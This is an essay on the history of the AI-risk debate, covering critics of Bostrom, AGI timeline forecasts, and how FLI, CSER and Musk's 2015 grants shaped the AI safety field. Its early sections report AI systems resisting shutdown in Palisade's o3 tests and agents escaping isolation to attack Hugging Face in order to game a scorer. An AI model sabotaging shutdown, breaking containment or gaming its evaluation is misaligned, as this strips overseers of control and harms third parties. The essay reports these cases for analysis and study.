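1. People have let machines make decisions for decades. Lifts determine when passengers reach their floors, and autopilots fly aircraft.
2. People have not lost control by doing so, because they create "the conditions and initial algorithms" that determine the decisions.
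3. A more intelligent machine can be a more helpful partner.
4. Any partnership requires trust and some loss of control. People keep it if the benefits outweigh the losses, and otherwise they end it.

He saw no difference here between a human partner and a machine. He wanted particular caution about military command, where a machine might one day decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Even there, he thought designers could build in enough redundancy and safeguards to make the machine's decisions no worse than people's.

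The second step applies to a lift, because its engineers wrote the rule it follows. It applies much less well to a learning system, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan explained in the same survey. Programmers understand each operation such a system performs, but it performs billions of them, and the resulting behaviour is not evident from the program. Its makers choose the data and the reward without knowing exactly what behaviour will result.

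The fourth step requires people to notice that the partnership has gone wrong, to be able to end it, and to be willing to end it. Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi threatens the first two conditions, because it has reasons to behave well until it can resist. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom MIRI quotes, gave a reason to doubt that people would be willing. He expected every large company and government to have to use such machines or be "threatened with extinction".

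Thomas Dietterich, another AI researcher in MIRI's collection, made a more practical version of Krauss's argument. He thought self-improvement becomes dangerous only when a system can give autonomy and resources to the new systems it designs. He therefore argued that people should limit those resources, which he called easy because engineers do it every day when they test new devices.

By 2025, researchers had run experiments on the ability to end a partnership. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave language models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, although Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. The model may have treated the shutdown as another obstacle because it was trained to finish its tasks, and this would be enough to make it a problem.

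In early 2026 METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its main finding, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, was that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. They lacked the means to make these deployments robust against people actively trying to shut them down, so Krauss's fourth step still held at that point.

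The second step failed conspicuously in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on a large number of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had made contact anyway, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test calculated their scores. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but still took part.

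OpenAI had set the conditions but had not asked for an attack, and the limits that Dietterich thought easy to impose did not hold. The case also bears on Pagel's argument that computers have no self-interest because they do not care about staying alive. These agents did not need to care about survival to seek information and access that nobody had granted them. Pursuing a score was enough, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence.

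It also fell far short of an attempted takeover. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. METR (2026) rates incidents of this kind on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeds its limits and one for how much it conceals. An agent can knowingly go far beyond its limits without wanting to mislead its makers.

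OpenAI noticed the problem but did not end it in time. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that OpenAI's teams had seen agents take unexpected actions and break out of test environments as early as May. Many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not say why. Greenblatt, citing OpenAI's account, adds that the compromise of the company's systems continued after 13 July.

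The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, mostly studied a single week, and did not assess the company's safeguards, so they cannot say whether reasonable precautions would have prevented the attack. Cotra told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments was a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives would be much more capable in six months.

Krauss was therefore wrong that people stay in control because they write the initial algorithms. His claim that people can end a bad partnership has held up so far, but it depends on machines remaining too weak to prevent them from doing so and on companies being willing to stop. Neither condition depends on whether an intelligence explosion is near. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) now doubts that the safety debate should centre on that question, and the July attack is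 some evidence for his view.

### Machines outside their comfort zone

Kleinberg and Mullainathan began with the example of a lender that trains a program on millions of small consumer loans. The applications all have the same format, and the program finds patterns that no person could find by reading them. If the lender then gives it the histories of a few thousand complex businesses, the program quickly starts to fail, because there are far fewer cases and each is more complicated. They called the area in which a program works well its comfort zone, which is narrow, hard to describe and easy to leave.

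They thought the program would cause trouble even inside that zone, as soon as people asked simple questions. A rejected applicant might ask what to change before applying again, an executive might ask whether a program that does well in the United Kingdom will also do well in Brazil, and a data scientist might ask what further information to collect. Nobody can answer these questions properly without knowing how the program reaches its decisions.

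The edge of the zone is hard to see from an overall test score. Suppose a program is right 95% of the time on familiar cases and 50% of the time on unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the test cases are unfamiliar, it scores 94.1%, which barely shows the weakness. In a new market where 40% of cases are unfamiliar, the score drops to 77%. The test result was accurate, but it did not measure how the program would perform in the new market, which the executive needed to know.

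Kleinberg and Mullainathan wrote that people may eventually have to deal with the all-powerful machine intelligence Bostrom worried about, but would "first" have to deal with machines in charge of decisions they are not intelligent enough to make. Thaler had complained on Edge of the opposite problem, that people trust simple models too little. The two positions are compatible, since a model that adds up a few relevant grades is easy to inspect, unlike a program trained on millions of loans. But those who put present harms first clearly did not share a single programme of work.

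Present harms are a reasonable place to start because they affect people now, and researchers can measure them and test remedies. But the word "first" also implies that the larger problem can wait until the smaller one is under control, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan did not argue. Postponing work on the larger problem would also have freed few researchers, if Häggström was right in 2014 that perhaps ten were working seriously on the control problem.

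The opacity these critics describe also makes Bostrom's problem look harder. A lender who cannot tell why a program rejected an applicant will not be able to tell what goal a more capable program is pursuing. Methods that make a system's reasoning understandable would help with both problems, so the choice between them is less stark than the objection suggests.

The range of problems that AI systems handle well has become much wider since 2015. A single language model now handles loans, legal questions and programming, and it can cope with many cases unlike anything in its training data. It was still hard to tell where that range ended in 2023, when GPT-4 did well on Caplan's exam and badly on Landsburg's.

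The investigators at OpenAI had the same difficulty. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. According to Axios, one of these agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not think it had deceived them, but they could not confirm this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had hoped that people would develop "a robust sense" of when to trust a machine's recommendations, but more than a decade later specialists still had to guess.

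### Centuries, decades or next year

The critics gave dates for different events. Krauss put a computer as efficient as a brain 120 years away, Hanson put human-level AI centuries away (later giving a median of 2150), and Nordhaus put economic growth above 20% a year at least 100 years away.

Only Hanson's date is directly comparable with most current forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

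The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

These medians are earlier than they would otherwise be because they exclude the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. With that chance included, the experts' figures imply a probability of about 40% by 2050 and 50% only around 2057, which is still almost a century before Hanson's median. The survey came before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel might well give earlier dates now.

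Other forecasters expect much faster change. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They count an AI researcher as superhuman roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November.

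Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that the METR report is evidence only about automating AI research. A system could be superhuman at AI research and still lack data about other fields, which it would have to collect from the world. Benthall made a similar objection in 2015, and METR's findings do not refute it.

These dates can all be right. A superhuman AI researcher might arrive years before a system that beats professionals in every office job, and regulation and physical bottlenecks might then delay growth of 20% a year for decades. A computer as efficient as a brain might come last, or never. Nordhaus could therefore be right about growth even if the machines Bostrom described arrive this decade.

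AI researchers have also struggled to predict when AI will reach milestones. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. An AI-assisted proof settled one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Many specialists thus shared the expectation of a long wait that some physicists and economists held in 2015, but the specialists' error is also a reason not to rely too heavily on a median of 2050.

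For someone deciding whether to prepare, the remaining disagreement may matter less than it seems. In November 2026, the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. They agreed that either probability was high enough for governments and companies to need a serious plan.

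## Effects on the field's credibility and recruitment

In May 2015, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, recalled that when he first took an interest in the dangers of AI around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone besides "random Internet crackpots" believed in them. By the time he wrote, Hawking, Musk and Gates had spoken up, as had hundreds of other intellectuals, from Oxford philosophers to MIT cosmologists. People now objected that a few academics and businesspeople might believe in the dangers, but nobody who really understood AI did.

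Famous scientists got people to listen to the superintelligence argument, but they also gave critics an easy target. Some of them helped to build institutions, and those institutions probably influenced who worked on AI safety more than any newspaper article did.

### The wrong kind of expert

Advocates knew that famous names helped their cause. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that physicists had helped to found in 2014, issued a press release titled *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It mentions Gates, Musk and Hawking in its first paragraph, before it describes any of the projects.

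Some journalists used the same names against the cause. *Popular Science* ran an article called "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". The news site Fusion contrasted Musk and Hawking with Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built AI systems at Google and then joined the Chinese search company Baidu. Even Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of FLI and a doctoral student working between statistics and machine learning, complained in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015) that the media focused "relentlessly" on Musk, Hawking and Gates.

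As critics said, Hawking had no special knowledge of how fast machine learning was advancing, but physicists are well placed to say whether nature permits a machine smarter than people. Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 op-ed with Hawking and two others, was a leading AI researcher, so the criticism did not apply to him.

### Alexander's list

Alexander answered with a list of AI researchers who took the subject seriously. Each had to be either a full professor with many highly cited papers or a respected scientist in industry, and had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence, or both. He found ten living researchers, including Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. He added Turing and Good.

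Alexander's list refutes the claim that no real expert was concerned. It can't show how many were, because he looked for people who agreed. His criteria also included researchers who expected superintelligence without fearing it much, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's heirs.

Two entries suggest that some researchers had kept quiet. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he risked "going out on a limb" in proper scientific circles by taking the singularity seriously. Russell reported that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately coming to think the issue was very serious. If so, people like Hawking and Rees, whose reputations were secure, could plausibly have made it easier for AI researchers to speak, though two remarks are thin evidence for this.

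Alexander also thought the two camps barely disagreed. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, called the singularity so far out that "we can write science fiction about it", but he also said people should think about even a very unlikely and distant AI uprising, design precautions and set guidelines. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, thought even a small chance of such scenarios justified time and effort. As Alexander saw it, both sides wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work, and neither wanted panic or a ban on AI research. They disagreed about whether the work could wait, which depended mostly on whether a takeoff might be too fast for anyone to react.

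This agreement was real, but it was easy to reach because so few people were working on the control problem that almost anyone could support adding a few more. It did not settle how much money the work deserved, and the shared opposition to bans did not last. In September 2025 FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

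One of Alexander's readers objected that people who believe in a technology are more likely to enter the field. The reader wrote that an unreasonable number of astrophysicists believe in past or present microbes on Mars, probably because optimists about such things choose that career. Alexander replied that critics could dismiss AI researchers as biased or outsiders as ignorant, but that anyone who dismissed both could never trust anybody. Another reader saw no contradiction, since two groups can be unreliable for different reasons.

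The second reader is right about the logic, but someone who trusts neither group also has no reason to trust the sceptics in either group, and has to judge the arguments directly.

In November 2015, MIRI published a digest of 32 Edge essays. It chose the writers for their work with computers rather than their opinions, so the digest includes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". It also includes three of MIRI's own advisers and one of its researchers. FLI republished the digest in *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015).

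Rob Bensinger, who compiled it, added in a footnote that computer professionals were not uniquely qualified to make predictions about AI. Mathematics and physics bear on the upper limits of cognitive ability, and economics and sociology on how people develop and use technology. This answers the expertise objection better than a rival list of names would, because the steps in Bostrom's argument belong to different fields. The professions were also hard to separate. The 32 essays include those by Gershenfeld, Lloyd and Mullainathan, who could equally be counted as two physicists and an economist.

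Better evidence of AI researchers' opinions came from a survey discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017). Machine-learning researchers put the chance of extremely bad consequences, such as human extinction, at 5%, but disagreed widely about whether this made the problem important to work on. After this survey, it was no longer credible to say that AI experts saw no danger, or that they shared Bostrom's urgency.

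### "The Idea That Eats Smart People"

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, thought the intelligence of the people who believed the superintelligence argument was itself a reason to be suspicious of it. In a talk to web developers in Zagreb in October 2016, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), he said that many people who worried about superintelligence were "freakishly smart" and could argue anyone into the ground. He wondered whether very clever people were especially vulnerable to the idea and especially good at spreading it.

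Cegłowski asked his audience to judge the superintelligence argument both on its merits, which he called the inside view, and by who is making it and what believing it does to them, which he called the outside view. He imagined visitors in robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. They might convince you completely within an hour, but you should still recognize them as a cult from their beads, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison.

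To Maciej Cegłowski, superintelligence looked from the outside like a religion for atheists, with an all-powerful being, several kinds of immortality, great urgency and a need for money. In his account, believers multiplied enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until no other problem seemed worth working on. He called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and out of reach of experiment. He also borrowed an idea from Scott Alexander, who as a young man had found one crank history after another persuasive, eventually noticed that they contradicted each other, and concluded that he should not trust his own feeling of being convinced.

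Cegłowski also gave inside arguments. Some were jokes about Hawking being unable to talk a cat into a carrier, and about Australian soldiers with machine guns losing a campaign against emus in the 1930s. More seriously, he argued that AI was succeeding because companies fed huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks, and he saw no part of such a network that it could keep adjusting to make itself smarter. He also argued that intelligence belongs partly to a whole civilisation. He thought Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were alone on a desert island. Lawrence had made the point about data a few months earlier, and Hanson had long made a similar one about innovation.

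Defenders of Bostrom's book replied that the outside view does not address the argument. They said it may justify a low starting probability, but somebody still has to weigh the evidence, and Cegłowski hardly considered how Bostrom would answer him. The opening example in Cegłowski's talk supports them. When someone asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, rather than judging the question by the sort of person who would ask it.

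The weight the outside view deserves depends on how much more common its warning signs are in false alarms than in true ones. Suppose someone gives a warning a 5% chance of being right, then notices a sign found in 90% of false alarms but only 10% of true ones. The probability falls to about 0.6%. Speaking in unison in a remote compound might be such a sign. But urgency, enormous stakes and requests for money would accompany almost any true warning of a catastrophe. If they appear in 90% of false alarms and 80% of true ones, the probability falls only to about 4.5%.

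Cegłowski pointed out that the Los Alamos physicists could trust their calculation because they understood nuclear reactions well, whereas nobody had comparable laws for machine minds. In 2016 this was a good reason to doubt long chains of reasoning about such minds. It is weaker now that researchers can test whether real systems resist being shut down.

He also feared that the people who ran Silicon Valley had built a powerful system of social control and were too distracted by a "crazy idea" to deal with it. That concern does not depend on whether the idea is false. If cleverness makes people unreliable about AI, the doubts of equally clever physicists such as Krauss should carry as little weight as Hawking's support.

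### Two institutes

Physicists had begun to organise before Bostrom's book came out. Rees founded CSER in Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Two years later Tallinn helped found FLI. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*, the other founders were Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna and Anthony Aguirre.

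Aguirre is a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he also co-founded the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports research in fundamental physics. Tegmark had helped him start the institute, so both already knew how to raise and distribute money for unusual research.

The founders of the Future of Life Institute were all volunteers at first. Aguirre is now its president and chief executive, and Tegmark is its chair, according to the institute's *Our people*. Krakovna and Tallinn sit on the board.

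### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The first large project of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn, FLI and CSER funded and helped organise it. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee. Nine worked in AI, including Russell, Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind. Tegmark was the only physicist and Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT the only economist. The organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another participant's statements without permission.

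Economists had a three-hour session on how AI affects work and income. Andrew McAfee of MIT spoke, and the panel included Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto and Hanson. A separate session was on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke there, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. Hanson's best-known objection was to the intelligence explosion, but the programme lists him only under economics.

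A week after the meeting, FLI released an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports more than 70 early signatories, including all three founders of CSER and two of its advisers, Hawking and Musk. Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) lists coverage in 13 outlets, from the BBC to *Industry Week*. More than 11,000 people have now signed the letter.

The letter in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is very mild. It says that AI is progressing steadily and could bring huge benefits, and it recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." It calls this research a significant expansion of a field that had mostly worked on techniques without regard to their purpose. It never mentions superintelligence, an intelligence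 explosion or extinction.

People with very different views signed the letter. LeCun did, and so did Etzioni, who later argued that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. The letter is therefore good evidence that AI researchers now considered safety a respectable research topic, but weak evidence that they accepted Bostrom's argument.

It also changed who vouched for the subject. FLI lists 86 prominent signatories, identifying only Hawking and Rees as physicists and only Brynjolfsson as an economist. Physicists had done much of the organising, but most of the other signatories worked in AI, so anyone who complained that the worried people were not experts now had to explain why Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the president of the main American AI society had signed.

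### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

A few days later Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would fund technical work on AI and the rest would go to economics, law, ethics and policy. Musk attributed the decision to the letter: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." That was probably not his only reason, since he had recommended Bostrom's book the previous August, was already an adviser to CSER and had spoken in Puerto Rico. But he evidently expected AI researchers' names to persuade people in a way that Hawking's might not.

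Musk's funding was large for such a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. FLI planned to spend $6 million of it in the first round, at $2 million a year, about as much as those two budgets combined.

Nearly 300 teams applied to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) 2015 AI safety grant program, and FLI chose 37. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded (*Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). The planned total was about $7 million, but FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the sum awarded at $6.5 million.

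These are some of the grants that bear on economics, forecasting and recruitment:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Research centre on AI strategy, with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Teaching reasoning skills to AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | Summer programme in rationality and cognition | $88,050 |
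| Michael Webb, Stanford | Economics of the transition to an automated economy | $76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | Summit on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |
| AI Impacts | Forecasting research | $49,310 |

Bostrom received about a fifth of the planned total. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described this as a £1 million grant to the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, and predicted that the Oxford institute would become the world's largest working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines.

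Webb, a doctoral student in economics, received about 1% of the total. Kumar (2016) summarises the problem Webb set out to study in *AI Researcher Michael Webb*. Technological progress depends on human effort, and people generally make less effort when governments tax it more. But as machines take over more work, the less skilled may need more support from taxes. Vardi, a computer scientist, planned to bring economists and sociologists together with technologists in Washington, where policymakers could attend.

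Two small projects addressed questions that the sceptics had raised or skipped. AI Impacts, where Katja Grace worked, could afford one part-time researcher for another year. It compared the brain's power with that of supercomputers, as Krauss had tried to do, and looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, which is relevant to Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, proposed to model how funders should divide money between near-term and long-term safety work when nobody knows how soon human-level AI will arrive.

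Most of the money went to computer science. Dietterich, who had written on Edge that limiting a machine's resources was easy, received a grant to study how a system can act safely in situations its designers did not anticipate. Christiano proposed to train systems to do what a human operator would have done if one had been involved.

Open Philanthropy was happy with the choice of grants but saw problems in the process. Some applicants did not know which kinds of research were eligible. FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and a few strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the grants had seemed too small to be worth the effort of applying, and that this was one reason these first AI safety grants funded rather little work on deep learning, the method that has since produced nearly all the most capable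 systems.

The programme's results are hard to judge. Krakovna said in 2018 that the first round had supported over 40 papers, according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), which was announcing a second round from the same gift. The number of papers does not show whether any of them made AI safer. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2015 that the research might not help, and it valued the grants partly for drawing mainstream academics into the field.

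The Puerto Rico conference also had some influence on economists outside the grant programme. Brynjolfsson led a group of economists and business leaders who wrote their own open letter on AI's economic effects, with specific policy proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* credits the conference with inspiring the letter. It was about jobs and incomes, so the economists it attracted were not necessarily joining the work on the control problem.

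### From statistics, mathematics and physics into AI

Krakovna's career has the clearest connection to the events of 2014 and 2015. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she writes that she became convinced through the rationality community that AI safety was important. The community is a loose network of people, many of them readers of Yudkowsky, who try to reason more accurately. Her conviction led her to help found the institute. Organising its events introduced her to AI researchers and moved her thesis towards machine learning, and she ended up studying how to make learning systems interpretable. After her doctorate she joined DeepMind's safety team.

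Krakovna acknowledged that she was working on problems of general AI before it existed, that many of her assumptions were therefore likely to be wrong, and that her research "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless". In AI Impacts' later *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 15 years at about 10%. She based roughly 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on empirical examples. Cegłowski could still object to the conceptual arguments, but there had been far fewer empirical examples in 2016.

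Christiano came from mathematics and theoretical computer science. He was a graduate student at Berkeley when he went to Puerto Rico and signed the letter, and he had debated Bostrom's claims about decisive strategic advantage in Grace's reading group the year before. The grant helped support someone who was already committed to the subject. In his proposal, he explained that people can keep a machine safe by approving each decision, but that this becomes slower and more expensive as the machine becomes more capable. If the machine instead predicts what they would approve, it may predict wrongly or face questions too complex for them to judge. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training systems on human preferences, which developers later adapted for chatbots.

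Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, had studied physics and earned a doctorate in biophysics. In 2015 he was working at Baidu, where Ng led AI research, and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications to FLI, so he knew what people in AI safety were proposing before he worked at OpenAI.

Amodei later drew his friend Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, into AI. According to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, Kaplan spent the first 15 years of his career in academic physics, then helped to build GPT-3 at OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In a conversation among the founders that Anthropic published, Kaplan says he had worked on physics for a long time, got bored, and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Amodei recalls that he never made an explicit pitch, but kept showing Kaplan results from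 AI models and pointing out how general they were until Kaplan agreed.

The Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* (2023) gives a grander account, in which Kaplan was pursuing fundamental questions about the universe, intelligence and the mind. Both accounts may be true, since people can have several reasons and tend to give the one that suits the occasion. But Kaplan doesn't mention Hawking or Bostrom in that exchange. The models persuaded him, and his training suited him to the later work on scaling laws.

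By 2023, so many physicists had made similar moves that Amodei and Midha (2023) spent part of an interview, *Improving AI*, discussing why. However, most physicists who join an AI company do not work on safety. Kaplan's work on GPT-3 made models more capable, and someone who fears superintelligence could reasonably see that as a drawback of recruiting physicists.

Webb is an example of an economist who made a career in AI without taking up Bostrom's problem. He went on to work at DeepMind and for the British government, and still studies how AI will affect jobs.

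### A small world

A review of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in *New Left Review* says that popularisers of science are nearly always physicists, and usually cosmologists, because they can talk about black-hole power plants and voyages to other stars. It finds the same pattern in AI safety, "with an admixture of wealthy industrialists". It adds that AI researchers took part, but that the AI safety movement did not originate with worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories.

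The review's description fits the founders of FLI and CSER quite well, but the rest of the field less well. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had developed much of the argument without help from cosmologists, and nine of the eleven people on the Puerto Rico committee worked in AI. Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines in his doctoral dissertation before he co-founded DeepMind. Physicists were more prominent as organisers and spokesmen than as researchers. The review also gives no count of people in the field, so it is best read as a description of the movement's most visible figures.

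Open Philanthropy disclosed several ties among the people and organizations involved in FLI's grants. Five applicants had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, as had one of the analysts who took part in the funding decision. MIRI, which submitted two proposals, had recently lost its executive director to GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. His successor shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. Open Philanthropy explained that its staff overlapped with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them had spent a lot of time on the risks of AI.

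Such ties are common in new fields, and Open Philanthropy thought the review panel had favoured neither insiders nor mainstream academics. Even so, support from several of these organisations did not amount to several independent judgements. Tallinn helped to found two of the institutes, Musk advised one and financed the other's grants, and Hawking lent his name to both.

The network's reputation also depended on matters unrelated to AI. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who later worked on safety at OpenAI, reviewed the journalist Tom Chivers's book about the rationality community. He described the community as caught in a culture war between authoritarians on its right and a "sneer culture" on its left. People who disliked rationalists for political reasons could dismiss their arguments about AI unexamined, just as admirers of Hawking could accept his.

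### What would have happened anyway

Several developments in the field came before the op-ed and Bostrom's book, and so cannot have resulted from them. CSER, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute all existed before 2014. Google bought DeepMind early in 2014 for about $500 million, and the founders insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale. GiveWell had already been discussing the risks of AI informally for several years.

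The physicists probably had more effect through the conference, the letter and the first grant programme. Tegmark, Aguirre and Krakovna helped to organise the conference within a year of founding FLI. Without it, there might have been no letter for Hinton and LeCun to sign. Musk, who helped to found OpenAI at the end of 2015, would probably have spent money on AI safety anyway, but might not have funded a competition open to any university. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found other funding, but far from clear that most would have. The physicists' most visible contribution was therefore to bring academic research on the subject forward, perhaps by a few years.

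Physicists, economists and statisticians seem to have had less effect on careers than on the field's credibility. Among the people described here, only Krakovna says that events physicists helped to organise changed the direction of her work, and she had already come across the argument through the rationality community and been convinced. Effective altruism gave others a reason to choose AI over other causes and, through Open Philanthropy, some of the money to work on it.

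Deep learning mattered most for people like Kaplan. Once one kind of model could do many things, physicists had something interesting to measure and companies willing to pay for the work. Those companies would have wanted people who were good at mathematics even if Hawking had said nothing in 2014. None of these accounts mentions salaries, but people rarely give pay as their reason for changing careers, and AI companies can pay far more than physics departments.

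A few careers cannot settle the question, particularly since they all belong to people who succeeded. This evidence would not include a student who read Hawking's warning at 16 and entered the field ten years later, or a researcher who stayed away because the subject seemed to belong to celebrities.

The economists' doubts do not seem to have kept later economists out of the field permanently. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) lists a recommended grant of $109,564 for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI. That is about $33,000 more than the institute recommended for Webb in 2015.
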